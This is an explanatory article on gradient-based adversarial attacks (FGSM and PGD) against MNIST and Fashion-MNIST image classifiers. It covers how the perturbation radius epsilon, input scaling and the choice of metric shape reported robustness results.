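# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers and the role of the perturbation radius epsilon

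## The two datasets and the epsilon-ball threat model

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image's pixels that makes the classifier mislabel it. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits. The network correctly classified one image of a 7 with a confidence of 0.9986. They then altered the image, changing no pixel's value by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the network classified it as a 1 with a confidence of 0.7069.

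The 0.15 is the perturbation radius, epsilon (ε), which is the largest change the attacker may make. The experimenter chooses it in advance, and almost any figure for a classifier's robustness depends on it. A claim that a network resists attack means little without both the radius and the way of measuring it, since a change of the same radius can barely smudge an image under one measure or ruin it under another.

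### Digits and clothes

Much of what researchers know about the effect of ε comes from two datasets of small greyscale images. The older one, MNIST, contains 70,000 digits handwritten by American census employees and high-school students. By convention, 60,000 are used for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a classifier receives 784 numbers and returns one of ten labels. The files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and experimenters usually divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. On that scale, a radius of 0.15 is about 38 of the original grey levels.

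The original MNIST scans were pure black and white. The grey pixels come only from shrinking the digits and smoothing their edges, so a typical image has a nearly white stroke with a thin grey edge on a black background.

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but contains images of clothing, shoes and bags. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built it at the online retailer Zalando from catalogue photographs of 70,000 products. They trimmed the margins of each front-view thumbnail, shrank its longer side to 28 pixels by skipping rows and columns, sharpened it, centred it, and inverted the brightness so that the article appears light on a dark background. They excluded white products, which barely stood out against the pale studio background. The ten classes are T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot, with 7,000 images each. Zalando's fashion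 experts had assigned the labels by hand, and a separate team had reviewed them. As in MNIST, there are 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and a researcher can switch datasets by changing only the address from which the program fetches its data.

Fashion-MNIST was meant to replace MNIST, which is popular because its small size lets people try out an idea quickly, but which had become too easy a test to separate good methods from mediocre ones. On *Fashion-MNIST*, the web page that announced the dataset, Xiao (2017) called MNIST too easy, overused and unlike the problems of modern computer vision. He pointed to a demonstration that a single pixel is enough to tell most pairs of digits apart fairly well. Clothes are harder to classify because they have more texture and more intermediate greys, and a pullover, a coat and a shirt can have much the same outline at 28 by 28 pixels.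 When Xiao and his co-authors ran a large set of standard classifiers on both datasets, the best accuracy on the clothes was 89.7%, from a support-vector machine (an older kind of classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes). With the same settings, it reached 97.3% on the digits.

These percentages are clean accuracies, the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. MNIST accuracy is now close to 100%. Hummel and his co-authors got 98.63% after only two passes through the training data, using a compact convolutional network, which scans images with small learned filters. An ordinarily trained network in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) averaged 99.36% over three runs. The 89.7% for Fashion-MNIST comes from a 2017 comparison that included no convolutional networks, so it probably understates what current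 ones can do. The gap between the datasets still matters for interpreting attack results. A digit classifier makes so few mistakes on unmodified images that nearly all its errors under attack are caused by the attack, but a clothing classifier's errors include a fair number that it would have made anyway.

### What the attacker may do

In security research, a threat model is a list of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on one in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because, without it, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

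Most MNIST work uses untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong label. Researchers also usually assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker can read the classifier's weights and compute its gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Carlini and colleagues defend this seemingly generous assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography against relying on the secrecy of a mechanism. The assumption is also practical, because a classifier that withstands an attacker with full knowledge withstands one with less, but the reverse does not follow.

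That leaves capabilities, and here some limit is unavoidable. An attacker with a free hand could erase the 7 and draw a 1 in its place, and nobody would blame the classifier for answering "1". The standard limit is a distance. Write an image as x, a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, another list of 784 numbers, positive or negative, whose size may not exceed ε, and the result must still be a valid image. All the images within reach form the ε-ball around x:

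B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and 0 ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ 1 for every pixel j }

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns 784 separate changes into one size. Two norms dominate the literature. The ℓ∞ norm ("L-infinity") takes the largest change to any single pixel and ignores the rest, while the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δⱼ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₇₈₄²)

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change each pixel by up to epsilon, regardless of how much the other pixels change. An ℓ2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

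The conversion between them is short. If the attacker changes every pixel by exactly ε, the ℓ∞ size is ε and the ℓ2 length is

√(784 · ε²) = 28ε

Changing all 784 pixels by ε gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 28ε. This is 8.4 at the usual ℓ∞ radius for MNIST, ε = 0.3, and 2.8 at the usual radius for Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1. An attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 who spreads the change evenly can move each pixel by only 0.3/28, or about 0.011, which is less than three grey levels out of 255. A radius of 0.3 therefore allows a severe attack under ℓ∞ but only a very mild one under ℓ2.

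A change with a small ℓ2 length can still exceed an ℓ∞ limit, though. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) shows MNIST digits that a network misclassified after one pixel was changed. If the change turns a black pixel fully white, its ℓ2 length is 1, well below 8.4. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 still forbids it, because the attacker may change all 784 pixels but none by more than 0.3.

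The second condition in the definition of the ball is that pixels stay between 0 and 1. Attack programs enforce it by clipping, which changes values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Clipping never pushes an image out of the ball, because the original pixels already lie between 0 and 1, so clipping a value that falls outside this range always brings it closer to the original.

Clipping to the valid pixel range restricts the attacker, and on MNIST it does so considerably. A black pixel can get brighter but not darker, so at ε = 0.3 it can only take values from 0 to 0.3, a range half as wide as a mid-grey pixel's. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measured this effect using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and then clipped the results. At ε = 4/255, about 0.0157, the formula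 28ε predicts an ℓ2 length of 0.439, but the average over 1,000 MNIST images was 0.335. The summed pixel changes were equivalent to about 460 pixels moving by the full ε. Most of the remaining 320 or so were presumably black pixels that the attack tried to darken, although pixels with a gradient of exactly zero would also stay unchanged. 28ε is therefore an upper limit on the ℓ2 length of an ℓ∞ perturbation, and actual attacks on MNIST fall short of it.

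### Counting successes and failures

Clean accuracy checks one point per test image. Robust accuracy demands the right answer on the whole ball around it. For N test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ and a classifier f,

RA(ε) = (1/N) · #{ i : f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in B(xᵢ, ε) }

where # counts the images that meet the condition. At ε = 0 the ball shrinks to the image itself and the formula gives clean accuracy. As ε grows, each ball contains all the smaller ones, so robust accuracy can fall or stay level but never rise.

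Robust accuracy requires a correct prediction for every image in the ball, which holds far too many images to check one by one. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice rules out an efficient general method. Experimenters instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Each successful attack proves a failure, but a better attack might also find errors around the surviving images, so the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) report that FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. The network's robust accuracy at 0.3 is therefore at most 6.4%, and this experiment doesn't establish whether it is zero.

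Many papers report an attack success rate as well, or in its place. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, define it over the images that the classifier got right to begin with. If A(xᵢ) is the image that the attack produces from xᵢ, then

ASR = #{ i : f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(A(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ } / #{ i : f(xᵢ) = yᵢ }

Take a classifier that labels 9,100 of 10,000 test images correctly, and suppose that 1,820 of those are still correct under attack. The estimate of robust accuracy is 1,820/10,000, or 18.2%. The attack has spoiled 7,280 images out of the 9,100 that it could spoil, so its success rate is 80%. One minus the robust accuracy would be 81.8%, and the difference comes from the 900 images that were wrong before the attacker touched them. The two measures agree in this way only for a classifier with a clean accuracy of 100%. In general,

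robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

which here is 0.91 × 0.20 = 0.182. The identity requires that an image misread at the start stays on the list of failures whatever the attack does to it. That follows from the definition of robust accuracy, because the unmodified image belongs to its own ball.

Either number can mislead by itself. A much worse classifier might get only 2,000 images right and keep 1,820 of them under attack. Its robust accuracy would be the same 18.2%, but the attack success rate would drop to 9%, and a reader who saw only the success rate might think the defence was excellent. The denominator of the success rate is also not standard. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides the successful perturbations by all test images, which would give the attack in the first example a success rate of 72.8%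 instead of 80%. The choice makes little difference on MNIST, where clean accuracies are around 99%, but it can shift a Fashion-MNIST result by several points, so success rates are hard to compare when their denominators aren't given.

### The assumption about labels

All of these counts give every point in the ball the label of the original image. Carlini and colleagues explicitly state the assumption behind this, that small changes under the chosen distance do not alter the true class. Under this assumption, if x shows a 7, every image in B(x, ε) also shows a 7, or at least nothing a person would call a different digit.

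The threat model assumes that a perturbation within the epsilon-ball leaves the true label unchanged, so any changed answer counts as an error. If the perturbation actually turns a 7 into a 1, a classifier that correctly answers 1 is marked wrong. The norm measures how far pixels have moved and carries no information about what the picture shows, so researchers have to judge whether the assumption holds for a particular dataset and radius. On MNIST, they have disputed it even at the customary radius of 0.3.

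A related limit needs no human judgement. If the balls around two test images with different labels overlap, the classifier can give only one answer at a point in the overlap, and that answer is wrong for at least one of the images. Under the ℓ∞ norm, two balls of radius ε overlap exactly when no pixel differs by more than 2ε between the images, since the average of the two images then lies within ε of both. Perfect robust accuracy at radius ε therefore requires every pair of test images from different classes to differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel.

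### Uniform grey at ε = 0.5

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no pixel can differ by more than 1 between any two images. Once ε reaches 0.5, every ball overlaps every other, and they even share a common point. Let g be the image in which all 784 pixels equal 0.5. For any image x and any pixel j,

|0.5 − xⱼ| ≤ 0.5

because xⱼ lies between 0 and 1. Hence g belongs to the ball of radius 0.5 around every image in the dataset. The attacker can turn each digit and each shoe into the same grey square.

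The classifier must give g some label, say "trouser". Every test image that is not a pair of trousers then counts as a failure, because its ball contains g, which has the wrong label for that image. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of trousers in the test set. On Fashion-MNIST, every class has a share of 10%. MNIST's classes are slightly uneven, and the most common digit in the test set, "1", has a share of a little over 11%. A program that always answers "1" reaches this bound, so at ε = 0.5 no classifier can have higher robust accuracy than the best constant guess. The proof applies to any classifier, not just neural networks, so better training or a larger model would not help.

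In the ℓ2 norm, the radius must be much larger for the same argument to hold. A purely black-and-white image is 28 × 0.5 = 14 away from uniform grey, and no image is farther.

For such black-and-white images, the ℓ∞ threshold is also sharp. If ε is below 0.5, black pixels stay below 0.5 and white pixels stay above it, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 restores the original exactly. MNIST digits are mostly black and white apart from their grey edges, but rounding the clothing photographs in Fashion-MNIST would destroy much of the picture.

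Mądry and colleagues used the grey image to challenge an earlier result. According to them, Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a radius at which any attacker could produce uniform grey and fool any classifier. (Mądry and colleagues refer to changes of "more than 0.5", but exactly 0.5 is enough.) Shaham and colleagues only plot accuracy against ε, so the 70% figure relies on Mądry and colleagues' account, and the objection assumes that pixel values ran from 0 to 1. If both are correct, the choice of attack explains the result. Shaham and colleagues generated these test images with FGSM alone, which at ε = 0.7 tries to move each pixel by the full 0.7. It therefore overshoots grey, which is only 0.5 away from black or white. The 70% may well be accurate for that one attack, but the network's robust accuracy at that radius could not have been much above 11%.

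## How 0.3 and 0.1 became the usual radii

An ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 or more is pointless because it lets an attack turn every image uniform grey. Any smaller radius is possible, but the customary choices are 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST. A 2014 footnote partly justifies the MNIST value, though it concerns a slightly smaller radius, 0.25. The Fashion-MNIST value seems to rest on precedent alone.

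### Ink or no ink

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM and argued, mainly from the limited precision of images, that a classifier ought to ignore small changes. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range. If every pixel changes by less than that, the classifier has no good reason to change its answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, this argument gives a radius of about 0.004.

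One of their demonstrations does stay near this limit. They fooled GoogLeNet, a network that recognises photographs, with ε = 0.007, which they describe as the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. (One grey level would be 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so GoogLeNet's inputs presumably covered a range almost twice as wide.)

Goodfellow and colleagues used a radius of 0.25 on MNIST, which is almost 64 grey levels. At that radius, FGSM gave a shallow softmax classifier, with one layer of weights, an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The precision argument cannot justify this radius, because an 8-bit file can record a change of 64 levels. In a footnote, Goodfellow and colleagues instead argue that MNIST images are "essentially binary", because each pixel roughly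 encodes "ink" or "no ink". They say a classifier should therefore handle perturbations "within a range of width 0.5", and that people can read the perturbed images without difficulty. A radius of 0.25 gives that width, because each pixel can move by 0.25 in either direction.

The precision argument applies to any 8-bit image, but the ink argument only works for pictures that are nearly black and white. In such pictures, rounding separates ink from blank at any radius below 0.5. This explains why the radius on MNIST can be far larger than 1/255, but it gives no reason to choose 0.25 over 0.2 or 0.4. Goodfellow and colleagues cite no experiment for their remark about human readers. The ink argument doesn't carry over to Fashion-MNIST, where the greys show the fabric and shape of the garment.

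### From 0.25 to 0.3

Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their MNIST networks at 0.3. They wanted the allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity. They adopted the ℓ∞ ball from Goodfellow and colleagues as a natural notion of it, and called more comprehensive notions an important direction for future research. Perceptual similarity alone does not determine a radius, and their description of the threat model includes no calculation or test on human viewers that leads to 0.3.

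The footnote does not quite cover the new value either, since a change of up to 0.3 in each direction spans a range of 0.6. Its reasoning still works because 0.3 is also below 0.5, so a network can learn to threshold the pixels. This is why high accuracy at 0.3 is possible on MNIST.

Mądry and colleagues also released their code and publicly challenged other researchers to attack their MNIST network with perturbations of at most 0.3. Researchers who tested a defence only at 0.2 could not claim to have beaten theirs. The challenge probably did more to establish 0.3 as the usual radius than any argument about the ink in the digits.

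### A radius for clothes

Wong and Kolter (2018) made an early use of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They trained networks for which they could prove an upper limit on the error under any attack within the radius. They kept the radius, architecture and training settings they had used on MNIST, and gave no separate reason for choosing 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, they used a smaller radius of 0.01. Their remark that converting the input to pure black and white is a reasonable defence on MNIST suggests that they saw Fashion-MNIST as the harder case, but it doesn't explain the choice of 0.1.

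Wong and Kolter's method may have limited the radius they chose. Their proofs rely on an approximation that became much looser on random networks as they raised ε from 0.05 to 0.25. Some of their MNIST training runs also failed to converge at 0.1 unless they started at 0.05 and increased the radius gradually. Wong and Kolter don't say they chose 0.1 for these reasons, but a much larger radius would have been hard for them to certify. Even 0.1 was difficult on Fashion-MNIST, where they could guarantee only an error of at most 34.53%, compared with 5.82% on MNIST.

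By 2021 both radii were routine. In *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021) tested at 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, "following common practice". They also followed it in using 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

Zhang and colleagues' results table also illustrates why such a convention is hard to leave. They took most of the competing results from the original papers, and those results are comparable only if they used the same radius. The table includes Wong and Kolter's Fashion-MNIST result but not their MNIST result, because they obtained that one at 0.1 and the table compares MNIST results at 0.3. Zhang and colleagues even added a footnote to say that one competing CIFAR-10 result used 0.03 instead of 8/255. A researcher who preferred a better-justified radius would have to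 rerun all the earlier methods to compare against them.

### The same ε on different scales

On the 0-to-1 pixel scale, 0.3 is 76.5/255 and 0.1 is 25.5/255. An attacker who must save the result as an 8-bit image can therefore change each pixel by at most 76 levels at the MNIST radius and 25 at the Fashion-MNIST radius.

The conversion becomes more important when a program rescales the images before classifying them. One common method is standardisation, which subtracts the dataset's mean pixel value μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, about 0.3081 for MNIST. If the attacker changes a pixel x by δ, the standardised value changes by

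(x + δ − μ)/σ − (x − μ)/σ = δ/σ

Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the difference between two images, but dividing by the standard deviation of 0.3081 does. A program that applies ε = 0.3 after this step therefore allows a change of only 0.3 × 0.3081, or about 0.092, on the original scale of 0 to 1. Other programs rescale the pixels to run from −1 to 1 by computing 2x − 1. This doubles every difference, so ε = 0.3 on that scale is a change of 0.15 on the original one.

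| ε as written | Real change if inputs run from 0 to 1 | Real change if inputs run from −1 to 1 | Real change if inputs are divided by 0.3081 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.092 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.185 |
| 1.5 | 1.500 | 0.750 | 0.462 |

These differences can reverse a conclusion. Hummel and colleagues attacked their digit classifier with FGSM on the 0-to-1 scale and measured an accuracy of 1.72% at ε = 0.30, 60.20% at 0.15 and 84.62% at 0.10. With an ε of 0.3 applied to inputs from −1 to 1, the same network would have scored about 60%. With standardised inputs it would have scored around 85%, and a reader who saw only "ε = 0.3" might have thought it fairly robust.

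### Radii in recent papers

Hummel and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by stating their pixel range. They tested seven ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.30, the customary value. Other recent work on MNIST uses much smaller radii. For example, *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) used 4/255 for its FGSM measurements, about a twentieth of 0.3.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also departs from the convention. It compares neural networks with kernel machines, which classify an image by its similarity to the training images, and runs ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks on several datasets, including Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST, it replaces the usual ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 with 8/255, which is less than a third as large and is the usual radius for CIFAR-10.

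However, they measured robust accuracy over a range of radii, and for 388 clothing images that every model classified correctly, they searched for the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that would fool each model. For the median image, a kernel machine without adversarial training took a larger perturbation to fool than the adversarially trained networks did. This search doesn't require a test radius, but the training radius still affects the comparison. The networks were trained only on perturbations of up to 0.031, so the result doesn't show how the kernel machine would compare with a network trained at 0.1.

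These papers are too few to establish how common each radius is today, but they show that a reader can't assume a radius of 0.3 or 0.1 from the dataset's name.

### A sweep to 1.5

Some published radii look impossibly large. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders*, Mandal (2023) attacked both datasets with FGSM at radii up to 1.5 and tested a defence at 0.60. The defence is a second network that tries to restore the original image before the classifier sees it, and it raised accuracy on the attacked digits from 26.48% to 92.09%. Mandal chose 0.60 because larger values destroyed the image's content and made the original impossible to recover. The radius for PGD, which takes many small steps instead of one, was only 0.15, so the FGSM and PGD results are for different threat models.

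Whether 0.60 is excessive depends on the scale of the inputs, which Mandal does not state. If pixels ran from 0 to 1 and the program clipped them to that range, FGSM steps of 1.0 and 1.5 would produce identical images, because either step would turn every pixel with a nonzero gradient pure black or pure white. But accuracy fell slightly between the two radii, from 5.31% to 5.23% on MNIST and from 4.44% to 4.12% on Fashion-MNIST. This could mean that the inputs covered a wider range or that the program did not clip them.

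This is weak evidence, because the changes are small and the measurements vary for other reasons. Mandal's two tables give different accuracies for the unattacked images, 99.01% and 99.22% on MNIST, and 91.22% and 92.06% on Fashion-MNIST. These differences are larger than the changes between 1.0 and 1.5.

Comparing Mandal's results with those of Hummel and colleagues does not reveal which units Mandal used either, probably because the networks are too different. Under FGSM at 0.30, Mandal's classifier still scored 72.74% on MNIST, while Hummel and colleagues' network would have fallen to that accuracy somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15. That would fit rescaled inputs. But under PGD at 0.10, Mandal's classifier scored only 17.23%, compared with 75.14% for Hummel and colleagues' network, which suggests the inputs were not rescaled.

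How large Mandal's radius of 0.60 is depends on how the inputs were scaled. If they ran from −1 to 1, it is equivalent to the customary 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, and if Mandal standardised them, it is equivalent to a milder 0.185. If they ran from 0 to 1, the radius exceeds the uniform-grey limit, and the 92.09% can apply only to this particular FGSM attack.

### The DeepSec dispute

The best-known dispute about oversized radii concerns DeepSec, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences that Ling and colleagues presented in 2019. Carlini (2019) objected in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* that several of DeepSec's radii were "too large to be meaningful". Its experiments on CIFAR-10 used ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.2, roughly three and six times the typical value, and some of its other tests used radii of up to 0.5 and 0.6.

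Carlini objects that such radii defeat the purpose of the limit because they let the true label change. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey. At 0.6, a black pixel can rise to 0.6 and a white pixel can fall to 0.4, so every pixel can take any value between 0.4 and 0.6 whatever its original brightness. The attacker can then draw a faint but complete version of any other image, for example replacing a 7 with a low-contrast 1.

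DeepSec also reported that attacks on MNIST succeeded less often at a radius of 0.6 than at 0.2. Every perturbation allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6, so the drop must come from how the attacks were built or tested and is not evidence of robustness.

Carlini also found faults in DeepSec's attacks at the usual radius. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, DeepSec reported a 30.4% success rate for its version of FGSM, but Carlini's own version reached 66% on the same network. When Carlini ran DeepSec's version 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so many of the differences between attacks in DeepSec's tables could be noise. DeepSec's PGD attack succeeded 82.4% of the time at a radius where earlier work had reported 100%.

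The two sides argued publicly on GitHub, which hosts the DeepSec code. Carlini (2019) called the choice of radii poorly motivated in *Epsilon values studied are too large to be meaningful*. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, Carlini (2019) also complained that the DeepSec team had generated attacks against an undefended network and then replayed them on the defended ones. The team replied to the second complaint that their paper openly assumed an attacker who knows the network but is unaware of any defence. They argued that attacks tailored to each defence depend heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a tailored attack is the best possible. They added that users could run the attacks directly on most defended networks by swapping the model file.

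Carlini answered that the paper should state this restriction wherever it draws general conclusions, because a conference speaker had already quoted it as evidence that existing defences withstand white-box attacks. The authors' argument is reasonable to some extent as a description of what they measured, but it does not resolve the problem with the radius, because at 0.6 the ball around a 7 contains a faint 1 whether or not the attacker knows about the defence.

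## How gradient attacks search the ball

Carlini's version of FGSM succeeded more than twice as often as DeepSec's on the same network at the same radius, so the result of an attack also depends on how well it searches the ball. White-box attacks usually search by following the gradient. On a simple linear classifier, a single gradient step gives the worst image in the ball. Neural networks are only roughly linear, so attacks on them need more steps and a more careful search.

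### A linear classifier

Consider a classifier that separates 3s from 7s. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and answers "7" if the total is positive and "3" if it is negative. Let y be +1 for an image of a 7 and −1 for an image of a 3. The margin of an image is

m(x) = y · (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)

and it is positive when the answer is right. Changing pixel j by δⱼ changes the margin by y·wⱼ·δⱼ, whatever happens to the other pixels. The attacker therefore does the most damage by moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin:

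lowest margin in the ball = m(x) − ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₇₈₄|)

FGSM produces this perturbation because the gradient of a weighted sum with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight, up to a factor shared by all pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is therefore exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts the weighted sum into a probability.

Suppose an image has a margin of 4 and the 784 weights have an average absolute value of 0.05, so their absolute values sum to 39.2. At ε = 0.05, the margin falls by 1.96, to 2.04. At ε = 0.10, it falls by 3.92, to 0.08, and the classifier is still barely correct. The label flips at ε = 4/39.2, or about 0.102. At the usual MNIST radius of 0.3, the drop would be 11.76, almost three times the original margin.

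The damage here comes from 784 small changes that all push the margin the same way, each by only about 0.005 when a pixel moves by 0.1. Random noise of the same size is nearly harmless by comparison. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.05 and the attacker chose each pixel's direction by coin toss at ε = 0.1, most of the changes would cancel, and the margin would typically move by about 0.14 instead of 3.92.

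The calculation assumes that every pixel can move both ways, but MNIST's background pixels are already black, so clipping cancels any step that would darken them. FGSM followed by clipping is still the best attack on a linear classifier, because it moves each pixel as far as possible in the harmful direction, but fewer pixels move. If the equivalent of only 460 pixels moves, as measured in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, the weights add up to 23 and the label in the example flips at an epsilon of about 0.17 instead of 0.10.

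Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on the MNIST 3s and 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the images before modification and 99% after FGSM at ε = 0.25. By the formula above, nearly every image must have had a margin below a quarter of the summed weights. Before clipping, the attack adds the same pattern to every 3 and its negative to every 7. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person would not readily connect this pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

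A ten-class linear classifier has a separate set of weights for each class, and an attack succeeds if any of the nine wrong classes scores higher than the right one. A single perturbation usually can't align with all of these weights at once, so finding the worst case takes nine calculations like the one above, one for each wrong class. Each uses the difference between the wrong class's weights and the right class's weights.

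### One step through a network

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but it does have a gradient. Let L(x) be the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₇₈₄δ₇₈₄

where gⱼ is the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel j. The right-hand side is again a weighted sum, so the attacker should again move every pixel by the full radius:

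x′ = clip( x + ε · sign(g) )

If the linear approximation holds, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, minus any loss increase removed by clipping. The attack needs only one gradient calculation. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to work on deep networks because designers build these networks from linear or nearly linear parts to make them easier to train.

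In this formula, ε is the perturbation radius only because of the sign function. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) print the formula without it in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. A perturbation computed that way would be ε times the gradient itself, and ε would no longer be the largest change to a pixel.

The approximation gets worse as ε grows. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) applies a standard bound to each small step of an attack, and the same bound helps to explain FGSM's single large one. If the gradient cannot change faster than some rate β, then

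L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g₇₈₄δ₇₈₄ + (β/2) · ‖δ‖₂²

and the loss can fall short of the straight-line prediction by as much as it can exceed it. When FGSM moves all 784 pixels, ‖δ‖₂² is 784ε², so the error can reach 392βε². Going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.3 triples the predicted gain but multiplies the possible error by nine. The bound is only a guide for real networks, because many of them contain units whose gradient jumps abruptly.

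In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss at small radii was often close enough to linear that FGSM produced images similar to those from PGD. As the radius grew, successful perturbations became less aligned with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed against it.

FGSM cannot stop early. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes that it always moves by the fixed amount ε and so explores the ball poorly. It tests only one point, which is a corner of the ball unless some pixels are clipped. An adversarial example at a distance of 0.1 also lies in the ball of radius 0.3, but FGSM with ε = 0.3 can step past it.

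### Many small steps

PGD takes shorter steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Given an image x, a radius ε and a step size α, it works as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the image back into the ball: return any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value, and clip again.
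5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of steps.
6. Restart from a new random point as often as the computing budget allows, and count the attack as successful if any run changes the label.

With a radius of 0.3, a pixel whose original value is 0.10 can range from 0 to 0.40. If the pixel has reached 0.39 and the next step would take it to 0.42, the projection sets it to 0.40. A later step can lower it again if the gradient changes sign, a correction FGSM cannot make.

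The ball has to stay centred on the original image. The formula in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* centres it on the current image instead, which is probably a notation error. Taken literally, the formula would allow any step shorter than ε, so the image could move much further than ε from the original over several steps.

Papernot and colleagues list a similar attack, which starts from the original image, under its older name, the basic iterative method. The "descent" in PGD's name is misleading because the attack increases the loss, as *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) points out.

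More steps and more restarts both make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3. FGSM left 95.6% of the test images correctly classified, and one run of 40 PGD steps left 93.2%. Twenty restarts of 40 steps lowered this to 90.4%, and twenty restarts of 100 steps lowered it to 89.3%.

### Choosing the step size

Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 in their main MNIST experiments, so a pixel can move at most 0.4. This is more than the ball's radius of 0.3 but less than its diameter of 0.6. Suppose the random start puts a mid-grey pixel 0.3 below its original value and the loss is highest 0.3 above it. After 40 steps in the right direction, the pixel is only 0.1 above its original value. If the gradient stayed positive throughout, a third of random starting values would be too low to reach the upper limit.

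This shortfall has little effect on MNIST, because clipping leaves black and white pixels a range of only 0.3, and the attack can move each pixel by up to 0.4. Fashion-MNIST images have many grey pixels, which clipping restricts less, so 40 steps of ε/30 would more often leave pixels short of the edge.

When Mądry and colleagues tested a range of radii, they took 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100. The steps total 2.5ε, which is more than the ball's diameter of 2ε. They chose this step size so that the attack could reach the edge of the ball from any starting point and still move along the edge afterwards. At ε = 0.3, each step is 0.0075 and the total is 0.75.

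Other experiments allow even more movement. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, took 20 steps of ε/4 on Fashion-MNIST, for a total of 5ε. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, took 150 steps of ε/10, for a total of 15ε, after trying six step sizes from ε down to ε/75 on several networks.

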